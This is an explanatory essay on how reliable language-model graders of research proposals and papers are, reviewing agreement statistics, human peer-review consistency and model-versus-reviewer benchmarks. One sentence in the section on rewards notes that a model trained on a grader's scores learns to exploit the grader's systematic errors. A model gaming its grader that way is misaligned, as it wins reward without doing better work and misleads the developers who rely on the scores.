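# How reliable are language model graders of open-ended research?

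## What does a model grader of research do, and what would make it reliable?

A language model is an AI system that produces text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. A model grader is a language model prompted to judge a piece of work. It either scores the work against written criteria or picks the better of two pieces. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, describes model graders as the dominant raters for open-ended tasks like summarization. Scientists and AI developers now also use them on research proposals and papers, which have no answer key. This raises questions that psychologists and examiners have studied for a century: whether the same work would get the same grade from another grader or on another day, and how well the grade reflects the work's quality.

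### Why research quality is hard to check

A computer can settle some research questions, such as whether a formal proof is valid or whether a program passes its tests. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus, but research often is not. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without evidence, that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light, and they gave up the idea only because of later experiments and theory.

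The obvious way to test a research proposal is to carry it out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, treat that as the ideal but explain that it seldom works because experiments are slow and expensive, medicine has no faithful simulator, and trying out flawed plans in the real world raises ethical problems. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, a test of how well models judge AI safety proposals, also point out that AI safety research often forecasts the risks of future systems, which nobody can yet observe. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgment, as scientists always have at this stage, when supervisors criticize a plan before anyone runs the experiment.

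Model graders take over some of that judgment in tasks such as filtering research proposals and peer review. To build their test, Baig and colleagues had a model write 80 proposals for each research question and used a model grader to cut them to 20. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) say automated research agents also need such filtering, so that they recognize an unworkable method before spending time and computing power on it. For peer review, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compares absolute ratings of papers with comparisons between papers and tournaments.

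Goel and colleagues go further and use the grade as a reward. A model writes research plans, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring plans more likely. A systematic error in the grader does more harm here than in a filter, where it loses some good ideas, because training the model on the grades teaches it to exploit the error.

### One proposal, from text to score

An example of an item, the text that a grader assesses, is an invented proposal of about 230 words to test whether training a model to be honest in English also makes it honest in Swahili. The proposal sets out a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach, but the grader has no results to assess.

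A rubric defines what each score means. Baig and colleagues wrote one for human researchers and also put it in the models' prompts. On their scale, a 1 is a typical idea from a language model, a 3 is something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 is at the level of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) A poorly chosen dataset does not lower the score, because the team can replace it later, but a project that merely repeats a widely read paper loses points.

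The prompt combines the item and the rubric with instructions, which can be framed in different ways. Baig and colleagues tried two framings. The neutral framing addresses the model as an expert mentor and asks for its own judgment, while the situational framing asks it to predict the score that one particular researcher gave. In both, the model has to write a paragraph of reasons before giving a score.

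Then someone picks the model, its version and its reasoning effort, a setting for how much text the model works through before it answers. To write the answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A short program then extracts the grade from the answer. The same prompt can therefore produce a grade of 3.40 in one run and 2.90 in another.

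A model grader sometimes gives no score. One model in the TASTE tests refused some queries, and Baig and colleagues replaced each missing answer with the model's answer to a slightly different query. If that also failed, they used another model's answer, so a few of the verdicts listed under one model's name can come from a different model.

The same proposal could have been graded with a different prompt wording, rubric, model or random draw. Statisticians call each of these conditions a facet of the measurement, and generalizability theory is used to estimate how much of the variance in grades comes from each one.

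### Scores, comparisons and checklists

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes pointwise, pairwise and listwise grading. The Swahili proposal was graded pointwise, which is also called single scoring. This takes only one query per item and produces a number that a funder can compare with a cutoff. But the model has to place each item on a scale without seeing any others, and if the scale is unclear, it can put nearly everything in the middle.

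In a pairwise comparison, the model is given two items and picks one. In TASTE, the model gives the probability that the first idea is stronger. Because a model's answer can depend on which item comes first, Baig and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose the model gives the Swahili proposal a 0.70 chance of being better when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The average is 0.575, so the proposal wins even though the model favored the other one in the second order. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) also uses both orders, and has the model choose a winner or a tie separately on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness.

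A grader that compares proposals in pairs doesn't need an absolute scale, but it needs more queries. Twenty proposals make 190 pairs, which take 380 queries to compare in both orders, while scoring each proposal once takes 20. Tournaments reduce the number of comparisons. A Swiss tournament pairs proposals with similar records, and Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, rise for the winner and fall for the loser after each comparison. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* describes two weaknesses. A model's verdicts can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so that no ranking fits them all. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the results. In addition, a comparison shows only which proposal is better, so the winner may still be bad.

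Listwise grading puts several items into one prompt. The TASTE filter worked similarly. Each prompt held about ten questions with four proposals each, in five shuffled versions, and the filter kept the proposal with the best median rating for each question.

A checklist rubric breaks quality into small questions. Goel and colleagues have a model read a published paper, write down the research goal behind it and draft 15 requirements that a good plan should meet. A second model keeps the best ten. For each requirement, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates, for example by being vague or overlooking a flaw. A requirement counts as satisfied only if that list is empty. The score is the share of requirements satisfied, so a plan that meets seven earns 0.7. Grading a plan is easier than writing one because the plan's author never sees the checklist.

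Small questions are easier to answer consistently than one large one, but the checklist adds assumptions of its own. In a sample from Goel and colleagues, the goal is to improve the documentation of software tools for language models. One checklist item requires a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. That requirement isn't in the stated goal, so a sound plan that used another method would lose the point for that item.

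### Reliability, agreement and validity

Suppose grader A gives four proposals the scores 5, 4, 3 and 2, and grader B gives the same proposals 4, 3, 2 and 1. The graders disagree on every score but rank the proposals in the same order, so a funder with money for two projects would choose the same two whichever grader it used.

The standard vocabulary keeps these facts apart. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, define agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. Reliability, for them, is the ability of a measurement to tell items apart, which they express as a ratio:

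reliability = variance between items ÷ total variance of the scores

Graders A and B have no agreement but are perfectly reliable for ranking. Graders can also agree completely without being reliable. If two graders give every proposal a 3, their grades are useless for choosing among the proposals because the grades don't vary from one proposal to another.

If both graders simply reward length, and the longest of the four proposals is the weakest, the ranking is as repeatable as before but wrong. It lacks validity, the degree to which grades track the quality they should measure. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. A thermometer whose readings jump about at random could not be accurate in any useful sense, so reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Research also has no more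 accurate measure to check grades against. Studies usually take expert opinion as the standard, but on the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, expert opinion is itself systematically flawed.

Whether harshness matters depends on how the scores are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this point about ratings of photographs, and it applies directly to grading proposals. A and B would pick the same top two proposals, but if the funder accepts everything that scores 3 or more, A lets three through and B only two.

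### Four statistics for agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same score. Its weakness is that graders who pay no attention to the work will still coincide now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, explain chance agreement by imagining that each grader rolls a loaded die, which lands on each score as often as that grader gives it. pₑ is how often the two dice would match. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

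Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst can count every mismatch equally or give larger gaps more weight. Alpha works for any number of graders, even when some grades are missing.

The intraclass correlation treats scores as quantities and estimates reliability directly. The absolute-agreement version for a single grader is the variance between items divided by the sum of that variance, the variance from differences in graders' harshness, and the remaining error variance. The consistency version leaves out the harshness term.

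The table below holds invented scores for 100 proposals from two graders who rarely leave the middle of a five-point scale.

| | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | B gives 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 2** | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| **A gives 3** | 4 | 82 | 4 | 90 |
| **A gives 4** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 5 | 90 | 5 | 100 |

The graders agree on 1 + 82 + 1 = 84 of the 100 proposals. Because each gives a 3 nine times in ten, they would often agree by chance, with an expected rate of pₑ = 0.05² + 0.90² + 0.05² = 0.815. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.815) ÷ (1 − 0.815), or 0.14. This low agreement beyond chance matters for finding the best work, since each grader gives five proposals a 4 but they agree on only one of them.

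Suppose the same graders score a more varied pool. They agree on a score of 2 for 28 proposals, 3 for another 28 and 4 for another 28, with the same sixteen one-point disagreements as before.

| Statistic | Mostly 3s | Varied pool |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all mismatches alike | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.20 | 0.88 |
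| Intraclass correlation, single grader | 0.20 | 0.88 |

The graders make errors at the same rate in both pools, but the quality of the proposals varies more in one than in the other. As Vanbelle and colleagues stress, reliability depends on the population of items being graded as well as on the instrument. A grader will therefore look much more reliable when tested on a mix of very good and very bad proposals than when tested on a shortlist.

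Percent agreement hides this, and it also treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Kappa can be low even when graders usually agree, if one category dominates. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, regard this as a paradox and advise researchers to use Gwet's AC1 instead, which estimates chance agreement differently. On the first pool AC1 is 0.83, which is reasonable evidence that two graders usually give the same score. But that score is usually an uninformative 3, so their advice is bad for choosing among proposals.

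Plain kappa also ignores the order of the scores. It is −0.23 for the four proposals that A and B ranked identically but scored one point apart. Weighted kappa accounts for order by penalizing large gaps more than small ones. When the penalty is the square of the gap, it estimates the intraclass correlation.

Because alpha is flexible, two studies can both report "Krippendorff's alpha" but calculate it differently, as the two alpha rows show. The intraclass correlation has even more versions. For those same four proposals, the consistency version is 1.00 and the absolute-agreement version is 0.77. A reader who sees only the consistency version can't tell that one grader is harsher. *Better Together*, which applies a rubric to intelligence reports, distinguishes the reliability of a single rater from that of several raters' average, which is always higher. In the pool of mostly 3s, the reliability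 is 0.20 for one grader and 0.33 for the average of both.

None of these numbers reveals an error that both graders share, such as a preference for length. What they measure also depends on who the two raters are. A kappa between two runs of one model measures the model's consistency, and a kappa between two models measures whether the choice of model matters. Only a comparison with people helps assess validity, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how well those people agree with one another.

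## How far do human experts agree about research quality?

Most evidence on expert agreement comes from peer review, in which researchers grade one another's papers and grant proposals. Agreement is low, and in most large studies a single reviewer's score has a reliability between about 0.2 and 0.4. Stable differences between the papers or proposals therefore explain less than half of the variance in scores.

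### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment as program chairs, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second, larger one in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Both times the chairs picked about 10% of submissions at random and gave each paper two separate sets of reviewers, usually at least three in each, with an area chair (a senior researcher) overseeing each set. In 2021 the reviewers did not know about the experiment.

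| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (in 2021, includes 118 withdrawn papers) | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would disagree on 35.1% of all papers. The 2021 committees disagreed on 23.0%, which is closer to that random rate than to full agreement. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is uncertain because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, and Cortes and Lawrence think the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could be anywhere from 38% to 64%. The 2021 experiment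 had five times as many papers and gave almost the same result.

In 2021, some authors replied in detail only to the committee that had scored their paper higher, which may have made the two committees more likely to disagree. Many of the disagreements were also close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a split as agreement if an area chair had marked the decision as one that could go the other way, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%.

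The committees agreed much more about weak papers than about strong ones. In 2021 a paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. But when one committee chose 29 papers for talks and other special recognition and the other chose 25, only three papers were on both lists. Those choices depended partly on how broadly interesting a paper was, so they may be more subjective than ordinary acceptances. Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers judging whether applications deserved funding agreed on 81–82% of the poorer ones but only 33–35% of the top ones. Experts therefore give a model grader the least guidance when it has to find the best few proposals.

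### One reviewer's score

*A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2003) analyzed about 10,000 ratings of proposals to the Australian Research Council. The reliability of one reviewer's overall rating was 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in science. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) studied 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found 0.26. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found 0.18 to 0.29 at four Norwegian funders.

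Agreement is not much higher among journal reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean inter-rater reliability of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17.

Reviewers agreed much less in a simulation of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications, with about three reviewers per application on each panel. The researchers found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques.

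The choice of applications partly explains this result. All 25 came from projects that the NIH eventually funded, so they were probably similar in quality, which lowers reliability. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed this effect with 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.34 across the whole set, but the estimate dropped to zero when they kept only the top two-thirds. They chose that top group using the same reviewers' scores, which shrinks the estimate more than choosing by true quality would. Even so, the zero in the imitation panels is poor evidence that reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones. It is better evidence that they can't rank good proposals, which funders often need them to do.

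High agreement can mislead in the same way. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found very high agreement among reviewers of European Union fellowship and training proposals. They suggest that the proposals' uniformly high quality may partly explain this. Of the four Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers gave the closest scores had the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores.

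### What averaging buys

Funders and conferences rarely rely on one reviewer. If reviewers make independent errors, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers from the reliability *r* of one:

reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Reliability of one reviewer | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
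| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 12 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 7 |

Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. The Norwegian funders averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviewers per application and reached reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application, more than most funders could recruit.

The formula can also estimate a single reviewer's reliability from the correlation between group averages. Before reviewers discussed the papers, the two NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.575 in 2021. With three reviewers per paper on each committee, that implies a reliability of about 0.3 for one reviewer, close to the figures for grants and journals.

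Using the same readers for every proposal may improve reliability more than adding reviewers. The Australian Research Council's usual process in 1996 drew on 6,233 reviewers for 2,989 proposals, so most proposals competed against work that other people had graded. In a trial the next year, a few readers each read all the proposals in psychology and education. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2006), in *A new reader trial approach to peer review in funding research grants*, report that reliability rose from 0.475 to 0.643 for ratings of the project and from 0.572 to 0.881 for ratings of the researcher. The comparison involves different years and fields, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A gain is plausible, though, because a reader's harshness doesn't affect the ranking when that reader grades everything, and the same is true of a single model grader.

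Discussion can produce agreement that doesn't carry over to other reviewers. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, set up four panels that followed NIH procedure, three in person and one by video. Reviewers scored their applications alone, then met to discuss them and scored them again. Carnes and Pier (2017) report in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* that agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterwards, but −0.05 between panels. The reviewers had spent part of each meeting negotiating what a given score meant, and each panel seems to have settled on its own standard.

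### Mistakes and honest differences

A reliability coefficient counts every departure from the shared view as error, including departures that a sensible editor would want. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 review score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general harshness + the reviewer's particular view of this paper

The variance in scores was 1.28 from paper quality, 0.24 from reviewer harshness and 1.27 from everything else. Harshness accounts for only 9% of the total, and correcting for it leaves most of the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence call the remainder subjective opinion, and conclude that it makes up half of the variance once they remove harshness. That label is too narrow, because the remainder also includes reviewers' mistakes, such as misreading a proof.

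Subjectivity may also account for more than half of the variation in reviewers' scores. In a simulation based on the estimate of one half, a second committee accepted 63% of the papers that the first had accepted. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, the figure was only about 50%. Cortes and Lawrence thought chance could explain the difference, but the larger 2021 experiment also found about 50%.

After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. The responses described three main situations. Some papers were borderline, and one committee felt more generous. On others, experts disagreed about the value of the contribution or the seriousness of its limits. Sometimes one committee had found a problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work.

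Only missed problems are clearly mistakes, because a reviewer who learns of an overlooked earlier paper or a broken proof should change the score. In the survey, 48% of responses were that the paper was borderline, 45% that the respondent's own committee was right, and 7% that the other committee was right. The chairs also rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. These figures suggest that oversights caused a minority of the disagreements, but they are rough because responses covered only 99 of the 203 papers and people do not readily admit mistakes.

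Differences in values are harder to remove. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, points out that reviewers have to combine a proposal's strengths and weaknesses on several criteria into one score. Suppose two reviewers both give a proposal 5 for novelty and 2 for rigor. If the first gives novelty three times the weight of rigor, the overall score is 4.25. If the second does the reverse, it is 2.75. Because they already agree about the proposal's novelty and rigor, no new fact about it would resolve their disagreement. An institution can reduce such differences by fixing the weights, but then it has chosen one set of values for everyone.

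Reviewers who share values can also disagree about what will happen, such as whether an experiment will work. Results may later prove one of them wrong, but a reasonable forecast that fails is different from a misreading. Agreement on forecasts seems especially low. In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers also judged whether a paper might have a major impact, and the two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, about half the correlation for quality scores. Part of the gap may be due to the impact scale, which had only two options.

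Hesselberg and colleagues found that disagreement was about 15% higher in reviews by specialists. They had predicted that specialists would agree more than generalists, as would be expected if ignorance caused most disagreement. Specialists may notice more issues on which informed people differ, although funders may also send them the most difficult applications.

Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond, in *Improving the peer-review process for grant applications*, treat low reliability as the most damning criticism of grant review. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, replies that some disagreement is appropriate, because experts can legitimately interpret the same criteria differently. Lee is right that low reliability doesn't prove that reviewers are incompetent. But if a different set of equally competent reviewers would have reversed the decision, the applicant's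 outcome still depended on who happened to read the proposal.

### Does human disagreement excuse model disagreement?

Defenders of model graders can argue from these numbers that a model shouldn't be expected to agree with experts who don't agree with one another, and statistically they are right. Suppose one expert's score has a reliability of 0.30, meaning that two such experts' scores correlate at 0.30. Even a perfect grader, which always gave the average verdict of a thousand experts, would correlate with one expert at only √0.30, or about 0.55. A model that reaches 0.40 may look poor, but it would predict an expert's score better than a second expert does.

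The argument does not show that a model with a low correlation is good enough to use. Noisy expert scores make it harder to tell a weak model from a strong one, but that uncertainty is not evidence that the model is good. A model that replaces a panel should also be compared with the panel, not with a single expert. The Norwegian panels' average scores had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65, so a model that only matched one reviewer would be less reliable than the panel.

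Repeated errors are another problem. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a review process must make errors, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because the same type of paper is then not rejected every time. Rejected authors do benefit from this inconsistency. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, at least 427 later appeared in other venues, and one received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. A paper with an even chance at each of three independent committees has an 87.5% chance of acceptance by at least one. If all three venues use the same model, and that model is consistently biased against that kind of paper, resubmitting it does not improve its chances.

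A widely used model grader needs to meet a higher standard than a human reviewer because any bias it has affects every proposal it grades, and running it again does not correct that bias. An individual reviewer's bias affects only a handful of proposals, and the rest of the panel may outvote that reviewer.

How much higher the standard should be for a model depends on its job. If each reviewer has a reliability of 0.30, adding a fourth to a panel of three raises the panel's reliability from 0.56 to 0.63. A model no better than a human reviewer could provide that gain cheaply, as long as its errors are unrelated to the other reviewers' errors. A model that decides alone which proposals people read should at least match the panel it replaces, and its developers should have checked which kinds of good work it marks down.

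## Do models' scores of finished papers agree with reviewers' scores?

Researchers have tested model graders most thoroughly on finished papers, because conferences such as ICLR, a large machine learning meeting, publish their reviewers' scores and final decisions. The best recent models agree with a human reviewer about as well as a second reviewer does. Reviewers often disagree with each other, so this is a low standard. Some common statistics also make a grader look more accurate than it is when it gives almost every paper the same score.

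### The AI Scientist's reviewer and its successor

*The AI Scientist* (2024) described a system that wrote machine learning papers and then reviewed them. Its reviewer used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write five reviews of each paper and then combined them. On 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, the reviewer matched the conference's decision 70% of the time, compared with 73% for humans. The human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. It is how often their decisions matched, excluding withdrawn papers. Those committees accepted about 26% of the remaining papers, so a program that rejected everything would have matched a committee about 74% of the time.

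The reviewer beat humans on F1, by 0.57 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a grader finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and it can reward leniency. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2022 accepted 1,095 papers and rejected 1,580. A program that accepted all of them would have an F1 of 0.58. Balanced accuracy is harder to inflate because it averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a program that always gives the same verdict gets 50%. The reviewer's balanced accuracy was 65%, and humans' was 66%.

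Sakana AI, the company behind the system, has since built a new version that writes five independent reviews and uses a model acting as area chair to combine them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) tested it on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Its accuracy was 69.1% on papers from before the model's training data ends and 66.0% on later papers. The corresponding human figures were 66.0% and 66.3%. The training data may have included the decisions on older papers, so the figure for later papers is more reliable, although the drop is small enough to be chance.

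### Three hundred papers, three models

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared three newer models on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference had accepted 100 as talks (orals) and 100 as posters, and rejected the other 100. The researchers chose papers on similar topics for each group, removed the decisions from the files and turned off web search. Each model reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions, and rated it 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold.

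| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, averaged for each paper | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, by much more than chance would produce. None rated orals detectably higher than posters, while human reviewers rated orals clearly higher. The models also used less of the scale than the reviewers did, and none gave a 0 or a 10.

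The AUC measures how well the scores separate accepted papers from rejected ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. We can calculate the AUC from the paper's test statistics, but these fit the published p-values only if the test covered about 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half the stated numbers. If so, the AUC is 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the human averages.

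The models' failure to distinguish posters from orals is weaker evidence against them than it first appears. An average of several reviewers' scores can fall anywhere between 4 and 8, while a single model rating must be one of a few values. The people who chose the orals had also read the human reviews. In the NeurIPS experiment, two committees hardly agreed on which papers deserved special recognition. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez therefore warn against concluding that models cannot recognize excellent science. Even so, a conference could not use a single rating from any of these models to choose its orals.

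Gemini's leniency would matter if a conference used its ratings as a cutoff for accepting papers. Its median rating for papers that ICLR rejected was 6, so accepting everything it rated 6 or higher would let in at least half of them. In their written reviews, the models complained more often than human reviewers about missing comparisons with existing methods and less often about computing costs.

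### How a narrow scale changes the statistics

A model can give nearly every paper a similar score and still rank papers sensibly. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review the same versions of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions that human reviewers had read. The human scores averaged 4.3. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and the two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, each averaged 7.9.

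GPT-5 scored papers more leniently than human reviewers did, but its scores correlated at 0.62 with the mean human score for each paper. Subtracting 2.5 points from each score would remove most of that leniency and leave a usable ranking. Llama's average score was 8.00 for accepted papers and 8.03 for rejected ones, and its correlation with the human scores was −0.01, so no adjustment could make its scores a usable ranking.

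Some statistics distinguish these cases better than others. Suppose a panel gives six papers the scores 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 8, and accepts those that score at least 6. The table compares three invented graders with the panel.

| | Lenient grader | Narrow grader | Constant grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4, 6, 6, 8, 8, 10 | 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Mean distance from the panel | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
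| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Correlation with the panel | 1.00 | 0.87 | undefined |
| AUC for acceptance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The lenient grader reproduces the panel's ranking exactly, yet it has the worst mean distance, worse even than the grader that gives every paper the same score. The narrow grader has the best distance and alpha, although it does not separate the best paper from the two below it. AUC does not detect that weakness because it only measures whether accepted papers outscore rejected ones. Correlation is the only statistic in the table that favors the lenient grader, but it does not show that this grader would accept five papers instead of three.

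Distance is a poor measure for this reason, but researchers still use it. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of linguistic bias, defines alignment as one minus the distance from the other reviewers' mean, on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports an alignment of 0.882 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.835 for human reviewers. Judging by the spread of human scores that Fichtl and colleagues found, a program that gave every paper a 4.3 would reach about 0.89.

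### Matching a weak baseline

For PRAIB, Żurawicki and colleagues used five models to generate 11,000 reviews of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha among each paper's human reviewers, then added one model to the panel and recalculated it.

| Panel | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers only | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| With GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
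| With OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real reviews | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| With Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| With Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| With DeepSeek-V3 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Most of the comparisons behind the GPT-5 row are between two humans, because four reviewers form six pairs and adding GPT-5 as a fifth member creates only four more. The row therefore doesn't show the agreement between GPT-5 and people. If alpha behaved like a simple average over pairs, the ICLR figures would imply an agreement of about 0.39 between GPT-5 and one reviewer, slightly higher than the 0.34 between two reviewers.

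GPT-5 was the only one of the five models that did not lower agreement. But every value in the table is far below 0.667, the usual minimum for alpha. Agreement between human reviewers is just as modest on another measure. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored a paper above another, a different reviewer put the two in the same order 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that disagreement arises because different people reviewed the two papers, and some reviewers are harsher than others.

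If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.34, their shared view of quality accounts for only about a third of the variance in each one's scores. The same is true of a model and a reviewer whose scores correlate at 0.34.

The remaining two-thirds could be random or could come from a fixed preference, such as one for long papers. The model would match the human baseline equally well in either case, so the comparison with humans is weak evidence of its reliability. Measuring reliability requires having the model grade the same papers again under different conditions.

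*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit the second possibility better. Reviewing agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude assessed 60 ICLR 2026 papers, and their scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. The agents might share a bias, or they might all detect some aspect of quality that reviewers overlook, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which.

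Żurawicki and colleagues also tested each model's reliability by comparing its scores under a longer and a shorter prompt. GPT-5's two sets of scores had an alpha of 0.76 for ICLR papers and 0.47 for NeurIPS papers. For every other model, alpha was near zero or negative, which the researchers attribute to the prompt's wording influencing scores more than the paper did. A narrow range of scores probably explains part of this. Alpha cannot be high when one set of scores barely varies, and DeepSeek gave 93% of papers an 8 under the shorter prompt.

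### Averaged scores and acceptance decisions

GPT-5's correlation of 0.62 in the study by Fichtl and colleagues can't be compared directly with its apparently much weaker results in PRAIB, because the two studies used different human benchmarks. Fichtl and colleagues compared GPT-5's scores with each paper's average reviewer score. Papers had 3.8 reviewers on average, and averaging cancels much of their individual noise. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.3, a correlation of 0.62 with the average corresponds to about 0.43 with a single reviewer, which is close to the 0.39 implied by PRAIB. The study also had only 50 papers, so the true correlation with the average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.77.

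Averaging also shrinks the spread of the human scores. In that study, individual human scores had a standard deviation of 1.9, while the papers' average human scores had a standard deviation of only about 1.2. GPT-5's scores, at 1.0, were about half as spread out as the individual scores but close to the averages. Llama's and Qwen's scores, at 0.8 and 0.7, were narrow even compared with the averages.

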